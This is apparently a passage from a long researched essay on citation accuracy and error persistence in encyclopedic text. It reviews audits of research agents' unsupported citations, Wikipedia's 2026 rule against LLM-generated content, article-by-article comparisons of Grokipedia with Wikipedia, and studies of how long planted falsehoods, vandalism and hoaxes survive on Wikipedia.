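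The WikiCrow study used a very different method, and its experts' grades imply a second estimate, that 29% of Wikipedia's cited statements about genes were unsupported. Biographies and gene articles have little in common, and neither study is precise, but it seems fair to guess that about a quarter of Wikipedia's cited text in general is unsupported.

Articles in which nearly every cited sentence fails are far worse than normal. Students writing their first article may also do worse than the average editor, but it is hard to believe they would do that badly without a chatbot. Language models probably caused most of the failures. Checking even 50 unflagged articles by hand would give a much better estimate of the share they caused.

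Careful writers also misreport their sources. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, kept a ledger of the quantitative claims in a set of published criteria for automated evaluators. An automatic check blocked publication until each claim matched a word-for-word quotation from its source, with the location. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One was contradicted by its source, and the other four overstated the evidence. In one case, two versions of the criteria had attributed the same figure to different arms of an experiment, and the mismatch was discovered only when a program compared them with the source.

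Gozel had read the papers and was under no deadline. Fifteen claims by one writer are a tiny sample, so the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 15% to 58%. The remedy is nearly the same as Wiki Education's, since both require the writer to produce the exact passage and not just name the source.

### What research agents cite

Chatbots that write from memory have an obvious excuse for bad footnotes. Research agents, which search for sources before they write, should do better, and on the question of existence many of them do. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave unsolved biomedical questions to three openly available models along with ten tools for searching medical databases, then checked the 4,863 citations they produced. Only about 35, or 0.7%, pointed to nothing. (A first pass had counted more than ten times as many, because it treated temporary loading failures as missing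 papers.)

A language model then read the title and abstract of each real paper and judged whether the paper supported the claim. It found no support in 15.9% of cases and only partial support in a large share of the others. A second model from a different company found no support in 10.6%. The unsupported share was 16.1% when the test was repeated on 149 full texts, which could contain evidence missing from the abstracts. Human reviewers without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, so Jeong treats the figure as an estimate until experts have checked it.

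One answer gave the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine as about 91% and cited a real paper, but the paper was an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the answer named the correct trial. Without the citation, the sentence would have been good training text.

Jeong also had a language model write a reference answer to each question, the kind of text a developer might train on. Nearly all the papers cited in these answers existed, but in a sample of roughly 360 citations, about 74% did not support the claims they were attached to. Jeong therefore did not treat the answers as a source of correct citations.

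Other fields have more invented sources. Jeong mentions a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of the references were fake, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses given by leading commercial systems were made up. A program can catch these with little computation, so they are the easier part of the problem.

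The broadest recent audit is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PwC. The team had 14 models write cited reports on questions drawn from a set of 130, then fetched every page the reports cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. The share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

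The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to information overload, since the links kept working and the cited pages stayed on topic. But the scoring may exaggerate the fall. It tested each claim against each cited page separately, so a sentence that combined two sources could fail against both, and longer research probably produces more such sentences. It also applied a footnote at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A language model judged the claims, and the team calibrated it on only 50 to 100 human-reviewed examples.

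The amount of source text the judge is given can matter even more. For the test of topic, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters. They do not mention a cut in the test of support, where it would seriously distort the results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that checking against only the start of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Unsupported rates from different automated audits are therefore hard to compare. The models in Onweller and colleagues' audit have newer successors, so its percentages are already dated.

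### How a footnote comes loose

Many sentences unsupported by their citations still come from real sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared claims in chatbots' answers with every page that the search had returned, cited or not. The citation attached to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, so readers had no way of knowing where the information came from.

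*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where this happens in three open research systems. In these systems, one program searches and shortens what it finds, another writes notes with citations, and a main program assembles the report. The researchers compared a sample of sentences from each program with the material that program had received, so they could tell which program introduced a mistake and which passed it on.

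Programs that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. Mistakes were much more common when programs combined documents. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, the search program made mistakes in 4% of the passages it copied out but in 62% of the sentences that summarized several documents. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose when the main program put the report together. In roughly 31% of that program's errors, its material did not fully support the sentence. In the rest, the information was there, but the citation had gone missing, was incomplete, or had never been attached to the notes.

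These figures come from 20 research questions, and the automated method matched human judgments exactly on 76% of a 50-sentence test. Still, they fit what happens when a person writes from messy notes. If one source gives a bridge's opening date and another its length, and the writer merges them into a single sentence with one footnote, the footnote supports only half of the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues told the main program to avoid uncited material and gave it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes. These simple changes raised the share of supported sentences by only about 5 percentage points.

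There may also be a cause inside the models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that writes from retrieved passages. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The presence of a citation is therefore mostly evidence that the model has learned where citations go.

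### Wikipedia's rule of March 2026

The English Wikipedia responded to this kind of text by banning most of it. A short guideline from 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a rule that also covers existing articles. Under the new rule, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions, on the grounds that text from language models "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies".

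Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models lets editors ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Editors may also use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance. On 22 March, the guideline called the permitted changes "refinements". The version that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduced five days later called them "basic copyedits". Both versions include a warning that a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it.

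404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported the vote as 40 to 2, while some outlets reported 44 to 2. The guideline doesn't include a tally, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, says only that more than 40 editors took part and overwhelmingly supported the guideline. The difference hardly matters, because Wikipedia settles such discussions by assessing consensus, not by counting votes.

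Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told 404 Media that complaints about machine-written text had been overwhelming editors. Bots can work around the clock, and earlier that month a suspected one called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

Enforcing the ban still depends on somebody checking sources. Because some people write like chatbots, the guideline requires more than stylistic signs before editors punish anyone, and it advises checking whether the text meets the content policies. Editors can act faster in blatant cases. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that by August 2026 they had extended speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion, to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs for recognizing them. If a machine-written page no longer has those signs and cites real books and articles, editors can't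 tell it from any other page without checking those sources.

### Who opens the footnotes

Readers almost never check sentences against the sources they cite. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged clicks on references across the English Wikipedia for a month. About one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference, with rates of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many people who clicked were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it contained.

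An article with ten views a day would get about 11 clicks on its references a year. If it had 30 references and readers spread their clicks evenly, each reference would get one click roughly every three years. The person who clicked would then have to read the source closely enough to notice that the claim was missing, and care enough to edit the article or complain. Readers check printed books and paywalled papers even less often.

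A footnote works mostly because a reader could check it, but few people do. Those who do are mainly editors who patrol new pages, reviewers of Good Articles, and opponents in a dispute, and they tend to look where something seems wrong. Fluent text with real, relevant sources gives them little reason to look, which is presumably how the articles in Wiki Education's audit lasted until a detector flagged 178 suspect articles and paid staff had a month to check them. Some of those articles had probably been live for two years by then, long enough to enter many snapshots.

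## Grokipedia and Wikipedia compared article by article

Most audits of machine-written text have covered no more than a few hundred articles. Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, shares so many topics with Wikipedia that researchers can compare the two across hundreds of thousands of articles. At that scale the comparison has to be automatic, so these studies mostly measure how similar the texts are and what they cite, and few test whether individual sentences are true.

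### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch on 27 October 2025. They worked from a published list of web addresses, paired the articles by title with Wikipedia's articles as of 28 October, and released their data. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.

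Of the articles they downloaded, 56% carried a notice saying that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. To find out how close the texts were, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens. A small Google model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two chunks with embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

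similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Identical chunks score 1. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. The paper sometimes describes these scores as percentages of shared text, which they are not. Two articles written independently on the same topic would also score well above zero. Without a baseline for such pairs, 0.77 is hard to interpret, and the gap between the two groups is more informative than either average. The score can also miss a change of a single word, as the paper acknowledges.

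The notice doesn't reliably show what Grok copied. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". The citations don't reveal the copying either, since only about 1 in 100,000 pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) modeled which articles Grok had rewritten, counting an article as rewritten if it lacked the notice that it was adapted from Wikipedia. The best predictor was the number of references in Wikipedia's version, with more references making rewriting more likely. Recent edits and reverts also made it more likely, while popularity made it less likely when the other factors were held constant. Triedman and Mantzarlis scored 30,000 articles with Wikimedia's quality model and similarly found that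 Grok had rewritten most of the best articles and had mainly adapted the stubs and other weak ones.

This is an odd order of priorities for a project meant to improve on Wikipedia, because the neglected articles had the most to gain. Rewriting sometimes did help them. For example, Wikipedia's career section on the Canadian actress Ellen David was one long sentence listing her films, which Grokipedia replaced with a readable summary and a table.

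### How good the cited sources are

Triedman and Mantzarlis first rated the cited websites using Wikipedia's list of perennial sources. They then used scores from 0 to 1 that Hause Lin and other researchers had made by combining several expert ratings of news sites.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally reliable" on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable" on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
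| Blacklisted by Wikipedia | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Scored 0.6 or higher by Lin and colleagues | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Scored 0.2 or lower by Lin and colleagues | about 0.01% | 0.03% |

The difference looks much larger when counted by article. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Part of this ninefold gap arises because an article with more citations has more chances to include a blacklisted one.

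Any comparison based on Wikipedia's own list of source ratings favors Wikipedia. Its editors wrote the ratings and remove sources that fall short, so the low share of blacklisted sites on Wikipedia partly reflects how they enforce their own rules. xAI never adopted those rules, and Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", which is largely a complaint about the sources its editors trust.

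The scores from Lin and colleagues address the charge of circularity fairly well, since Wikipedia's editors did not write them and the results agree in direction. They don't settle it, because expert raters may share the editors' preferences. Neither set of ratings covers most citations. The three categories from Wikipedia's list in the table add up to about 16% of Wikipedia's citations and 13% of Grokipedia's.

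Grokipedia's sourcing is probably looser, then, but the extreme sites that made the news account for a tiny share of its citations. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Indicator, a publication for which Mantzarlis previewed the data, reported 2.6 million citations to all the sources that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly, or 6.0%, which implies about 43 million citations in total. Counts of cited websites also don't show what each citation is for. An article can acceptably cite a bad source for what that source itself published if it says how bad the source is. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count" conspiracy theory cites InfoWars in this way but didn't include that warning.

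Some of Grokipedia's sources would be unacceptable under almost any list. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations that people had had with Grok and shared on X, so the model that writes Grokipedia was using its own answers as sources. One of these citations, for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, links to a chat in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok ended its answer by calling some of the material speculative.

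### Twice as many citations, or fewer

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited almost twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Two other studies found that it cited fewer.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, started with the 20,000 most-edited articles on the English Wikipedia, left out lists and calendar pages, and kept the 17,790 pairs in which both versions had at least 500 words. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a later version of the paper in May 2026. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared 1,000 pairs chosen from the most-revised articles, using pages downloaded in September 2026.

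| Study | Citations per article, Wikipedia | Citations per article, Grokipedia | Per 1,000 words, Wikipedia | Per 1,000 words, Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | about 25 | about 49 | not given | not given |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | about 220 | about 160 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 337 | 258 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

(The figures marked "about" are estimates from the studies' totals and averages.)

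Differences in how the studies counted citations explain only part of the conflict. One study counted totals and the others counted citations per word. Grokipedia's articles are longer, so they could have more citations in total but fewer per word. In the two studies of heavily edited articles, however, Grokipedia also had fewer citations in total.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of articles. An ordinary Wikipedia article is short and has a couple of dozen references, while those on Lenin and Stalin have well over a thousand each. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that Grokipedia added about 21 citations for every 1,000 words, almost regardless of the topic. Grok therefore tends to add references when it expands a short article, but has fewer than Wikipedia on famous topics where volunteers have been adding sources for twenty years.

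Changes to Grokipedia probably did not cause the disagreement. The first two studies collected their pages within two weeks of each other and still disagreed. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had copies of 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 and September 2026, and the median change in citations per word was only 0.1%. Counting rules may have contributed slightly, since Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted every source when a Wikipedia footnote listed several.

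Mehdizadeh and colleagues say that the steady rate is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they cannot see how Grok chooses its citations. If Grok does follow a quota, the number of footnotes in a Grokipedia article is a very poor measure of how well it was researched. On Wikipedia, a cluster of footnotes often marks a sentence that somebody disputed.

### Books, newspapers and think tanks

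Mehdizadeh and colleagues mainly studied what kinds of authority the two encyclopedias rely on. They had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories, then repeated this for 200 of Wikipedia's "vital articles", which editors select for importance rather than editing activity.

| Share of citations | Wikipedia, most revised | Grokipedia, most revised | Wikipedia, vital | Grokipedia, vital |
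|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| Opinion | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| User-generated | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

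The academic row seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, but the two studies measured different things. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted websites, and found 19 academic ones among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. Those top 100 covered only 25% to 30% of the citations. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work itself, so a scholarly biography of Stalin counted as academic even if the citation linked to the Internet Archive or had no link. A count of academic websites misses the books on Google Books and the Internet Archive, which receive about a tenth of Wikipedia's citations.

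Access to books probably explains much of the gap. Wikipedia's editors can cite printed books they own, whereas Grok seems to work mainly from web pages. The article pairs whose sources differed most included the American Revolutionary War, the Holocaust and Joan of Arc, all subjects with a large scholarly literature in print.

The categories describe types of source and do not rank them. A census table is a better source for a city's population than a journal article that quotes it, so a larger share of government sources could be an improvement. More citations to forums and personal posts are harder to defend. The labels are also imperfect. A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a test sample, and where the two disagreed, human coders often disagreed too. Such errors could confuse news with opinion, but they are unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one in academic sources.

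By September 2026 Grokipedia had also begun to cite itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 such citations in 29 of the 1,000 articles they studied. Wikipedia doesn't allow its editors to cite Wikipedia articles as sources.

### Political leaning

Yasseri and Mohammadi combined measures of shared vocabulary, shared phrases, meaning and style into one similarity score. The scores formed two clusters, close copies and articles that differed a great deal. Trinity College Dublin's statement on the published version, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), puts the share of more extensively rewritten articles at 66%. In Triedman and Mantzarlis's data, only 44% of articles lacked the Wikipedia notice, but Grok tended to rewrite heavily edited articles. Articles on politics, geography, history, business and religion diverged most.

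To measure political leaning, Yasseri and Mohammadi used a dataset that scores news outlets from −1 (left) to 1 (right) to look up the websites each article linked to. They averaged the scores, counting an outlet once for every link, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. The outlet scores come from social media sharing patterns, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*.

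Grokipedia articles that closely copied Wikipedia hardly shifted politically. The rewritten articles moved to the right on average but still cited mostly left-leaning outlets. According to Trinity College Dublin, the topics with a consistent shift were religion, history, and literature and art. The preprint listed languages and business along with religion and history, so the exact ranking of topics is probably not very stable.

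This method does not measure how an article uses its sources. For example, a writer can cite a left-leaning newspaper to attack it. The leaning of the cited outlets also matters less for training, because the training data usually includes an article's wording but not its footnotes.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, examined the articles' wording. They collected the biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. They calculated an article's lean by subtracting its average liberal probability from its average conservative probability.

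In the February data, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the Republicans and 53% of the Democrats. Koch and Posztos also compared lean with a standard left–right score calculated from congressional votes, using the 1,022 politicians in the November data who had served in Congress. On Grokipedia, lean rose by 0.437 per unit of that score, compared with 0.210 on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore sounded more liberal than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative sounded more conservative. Biographies of Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on showed no extra shift.

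That pattern looks more like a model writing about each politician in the voice of their supporters than a campaign for one party. But the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier estimates a probability of nearly 1 that its author supports conservatives, compared with nearly 0 for Wikipedia's. The phrase could be a fair description of DeWine. Grokipedia's slope may be steeper partly because it writes more about politicians' positions, and Koch and Posztos say that separating description from support would require people to label individual sentences.

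### Why agreement between them proves little

A person checking a fact, or a program filtering training data, might treat a claim as confirmed if both encyclopedias make it. If Grok copied the claim from Wikipedia, its appearance in Grokipedia adds no evidence. Both sites printed that the power station was "Commissioned on 1996", but the repetition doesn't make the phrase correct, nor would it correct a wrong date or a false quotation.

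A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much copying matters. Suppose that 5% of Wikipedia's claims are wrong. Suppose that a second encyclopedia, written independently, is also wrong 5% of the time, but repeats Wikipedia's particular mistake in only a tenth of those cases. If the two agree on a claim, the chance that it is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.005) ÷ (0.05 × 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.03%

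If the second encyclopedia copied half of its claims from Wikipedia and nobody knows which half, the chance that a claim the two agree on is wrong is about 2.6%. Agreement cuts the risk by half in this case, but would cut it to less than a hundredth if the two had been written independently.

The real situation is probably worse in one respect, because Grok mostly left Wikipedia's weaker articles alone and Grokipedia copies them most faithfully. These articles tend to have few references and few editors, so their errors are the least likely to have been caught.

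Rewriting a Wikipedia article doesn't make it an independent source. Hadad and colleagues mapped the people and groups in both encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and what each did to the others. The resulting networks were largely the same. Paraphrased errors are also harder to filter out of training data than copied ones, because deduplication can remove a word-for-word copy but may keep two differently worded versions of the same error. And when a Wikipedia editor corrects the original, Grokipedia's version stays wrong until Grok revises it.

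Similar wording does not guarantee similar accuracy. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares Grokipedia with LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from what it had learned in training. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's was, but when the researchers checked claims against Wikipedia, Grokipedia's share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower than LLMpedia's and its share of false ones more than twice as high. The researchers built LLMpedia themselves, so the comparison deserves some caution.

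Some of Grokipedia's problems come from what Grok adds to Wikipedia's text. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was copied from Wikipedia, with a new line saying that her father had died in May 2021. The citation for that line was to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. A reader who recognized the rest of the article from Wikipedia would have had no reason to suspect the addition.

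### Bill Adair reads about himself

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked two articles that he was well placed to judge. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that one article merged him with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. It described 19 years in the minor leagues and a short period managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970, followed by a career in journalism and a Pulitzer Prize.

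Wikipedia has separate articles on the Bill Adair who managed the White Sox and the Bill Adair who founded PolitiFact, and Grokipedia borrowed heavily from both. Much of the merged biography could therefore pass a check of each sentence against its source. To catch the error, a checker has to notice that the sources are about different people. This is easy for a human who reads the whole article, but a program that checks one claim at a time can easily miss it.

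The other article was about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in it. Only seven were inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never received. The article was 5,600 words long and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, while Wikipedia's article on him had 700 words and no errors.

Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn something from Grokipedia. His Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events, gives too little weight to larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites, he writes, and it can add context and balance that Wikipedia often lacks. But the errors average one every 175 words, so an editor who wanted to use those details would have to check nearly every paragraph first.

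## How long false statements survive on Wikipedia

Adair's count of 32 errors covers one article on one day. Whether a snapshot includes an error also depends on how long the error stays up. Some researchers have planted false statements in Wikipedia and tracked how long they lasted. Others have used page histories to measure how long real vandalism and hoaxes survived.

### Planted errors

In an early test, Alexander Halavais, a professor, added several obscure falsehoods to Wikipedia, such as that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). But an editor who finds one bad change can check the same user's other edits, so errors planted by one user are easier to clear than the same number from different users.

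The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to limit this effect in a test at the end of 2007. Magnus's raw data, published in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 invented claims, nearly all in biographies of philosophers. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15, flagged three as doubtful, and left the other 18 untouched. Even so, six of the removals came from two editors, who each found one fib and then removed the next two.

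Some results are easy to understand. Editors removed the claim that Hegel had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer, and left the one that Kant's friends had admired his poetry. But they also left a claim that the minor philosopher Salomon Maimon had died of a wound from a duel, and one on Karl Popper's much more prominent page about how milking a cow affects the mind. The false claim that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol lasted almost 52 hours. Then a vandal added obscenities to the article, and the editor who removed them noticed the wrestling claim and tagged it two minutes later.

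The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes for the false statements that somebody caught, and about twice that for those in less prominent articles. Half of the 36 false statements got no response within 48 hours, so the median for all of them was at least about two days.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG had started running between the two tests. Both tests were small, but the similarity suggests that the bot does little about polite, plausible falsehoods.

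Planting errors is hard to defend to the people who have to remove them, and Wikipedia's rules forbid it. Readers who looked up Kant or Descartes on those days may have believed what they read, and a site that copied the page could have kept the error for years. The practice also takes up volunteers' time. One patroller sent Magnus's address increasingly stern warnings, ending with a final warning.

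The argument for planting errors despite the harm is that the researcher knows about every one, including those nobody finds, which studies of past corrections miss. For many purposes, though, a harmless alternative is to have experts mark errors in finished articles, as *Nature*'s reviewers did, and then use the page histories to find when each error was added. Dating the 162 errors on *Nature*'s list would have produced a sample of exactly the kind that snapshots capture.

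### Vandalism and the bot that removes it

Vandalism usually disappears much faster than Magnus's fibs did. In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004), Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave drew each article's history as colored bands, with mass deletions appearing as sudden gaps. In data from May 2003, the median mass deletion lasted 2.8 minutes, or 1.7 minutes if the vandal had added an obscenity. They concluded that most readers would never see the effects of vandalism.

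Three years later, *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, by Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, measured damage by how many times people viewed it. Editors repaired 42% of the damage almost immediately, before it could mislead anyone. The chance that a page view showed damage was small but rising, and Wikipedia had so many readers that they still viewed damaged pages hundreds of millions of times.

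By 2011, bots were doing much of this work. ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of that year, for days or weeks at a time, and Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used the outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. The average time to revert a damaging edit almost doubled while the bot was down. Editors also reverted a smaller share of the damage during the outages, but they eventually reverted the rest. Most language editions have never had such a bot. A list on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the foundation tracks its software work, includes only nine that do.

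### Which hoaxes last

A hoax is vandalism designed to look true. For *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 articles about invented people, places and events that English Wikipedia editors had eventually flagged and deleted. Trusted editors check each new article, usually within an hour, in a process called patrol. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived after patrol.

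| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

Nearly all hoaxes that are caught are caught during patrol. A hoax that survives its first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to keep surviving. These figures understate how long hoaxes survive, because they leave out every hoax that nobody had found. Kumar and colleagues ran a program to look for more hoaxes on Wikipedia and found an article on Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had been there for nearly seven years.

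The study classed 301 hoaxes as successful because they had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. Their median length was 134 words, compared with 71 for genuine articles created on the same days. They had about as many links to other Wikipedia articles as the genuine ones did (a median of 11, compared with 12), whereas the median hoax caught at patrol had none.

This could just mean that patrollers were careless or that few people read the pages, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore showed people pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asked which was fake, without letting them search the web. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust longer articles with more links and formatting. A program that also considered the creator's editing record and how other articles connected to the topic was right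 86% of the time. When it could use only the article's appearance, it did no better than guessing, because the researchers had matched the hoaxes and genuine articles on appearance. This is bad news for machine-written articles, since a language model can produce a correct-looking page on anything.

False statements inside genuine articles are harder to study because Wikipedia has no way to label a single fact as a hoax. The longest-lasting hoax known in 2015 was a whole article, on the invented Aboriginal god Jar'Edo Wens, which lasted nine years, nine months and three days, according to IOL. An invented claim in the article on Amelia Bedelia, a character in children's books, lasted more than five years and came to light only because one of its writers was a journalist and confessed. Many people had noticed the claim and none had suspected it, according to the Signpost, as reported in infoDOCKET's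 *The Signpost Asks, “How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?”* (2014). The confession led readers to admit to or point out several others in comment threads, including a false origin for the name Verizon, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014).

Honest mistakes can last as long as hoaxes. Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues found 1,181 citations on Wikipedia to scientific papers that journals had retracted. Editors had added just over half of them in good faith, before the retraction. The median time to correct these was 3.68 years, Retraction Watch reports in *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true, so this doesn't exactly measure how long false statements last. It does show how slowly editors react when a source is retracted but nothing on the page changes.

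### Why the typical repair time misleads

With medians of a few minutes for vandalism, a snapshot might seem likely to contain very few errors. But the number it contains depends on the average lifetime, which can be far longer than the median. The relation is known in the study of queues as Little's law, and it holds as long as the rates are steady:

errors present = errors arriving per day × average lifetime in days

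Suppose that 100 errors arrive every day, that editors fix 95 of them in an hour, and that the other five last a year.

| Kind of error | Arriving per day | Lifetime | Present at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 95 | 1 hour | about 4 |
| Long-lived | 5 | 1 year | 1,825 |

The same result comes from adding up the hours. The 95 short-lived errors last 95 hours between them and the five long-lived ones last 43,800, so the five account for

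43,800 ÷ 43,895 ≈ 99.8%

of the total. The median error lasts an hour, and yet practically every error in the snapshot is one that lasts a year. Taking several snapshots doesn't help either. With two dumps a month, a year-long error gets into about 24 of them, while an hour-long one has a chance of about 1 in 365 of getting into any.

If the bot outage made the short-lived errors in this example last two hours instead of one, the snapshot would contain about four more errors than the original 1,829. But if one of the 95 slipped past everybody each day and lasted a year, the snapshot would contain 365 more. The bot's speed therefore hardly matters for training data, as long as people eventually find everything it would have caught.

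Real lifetimes are about as lopsided as the invented ones. In a 2009 study in The Signpost, a Wikipedia editor looked for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each of 100 random articles and found 25 cases. Editors had already fixed 23 of them, in a median time of four minutes. The fastest 16 repairs took 53 minutes in total. The slowest took 106 days, 89% of the total for all 23.

The editor argued that the mean is meaningless for numbers like these and only the median is useful. The median does show how long typical vandalism lasts, but it ignores the long-lived cases that a snapshot is most likely to catch. The mean is the right measure for a snapshot, but it is very hard to estimate because a single case can double it. The two cases that nobody had fixed are more informative, because a snapshot of those 100 articles taken that day would have contained them.

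The sample was small, and other editors pointed out flaws in it. It was drawn from articles instead of edits, which gave rarely edited pages too much weight and probably made the median too long. The search also stopped at the latest vandalism, so it could miss an older, subtler change that was still on the page.

The hoaxes show the same pattern in a much larger sample. The 4% that lasted more than a month account for at least about 85% of the total time that hoaxes spent on Wikipedia. This figure is a minimum because it uses the longest time the table allows for each hoax caught within a month and the shortest time it allows for each of the others.

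### Filtering by age

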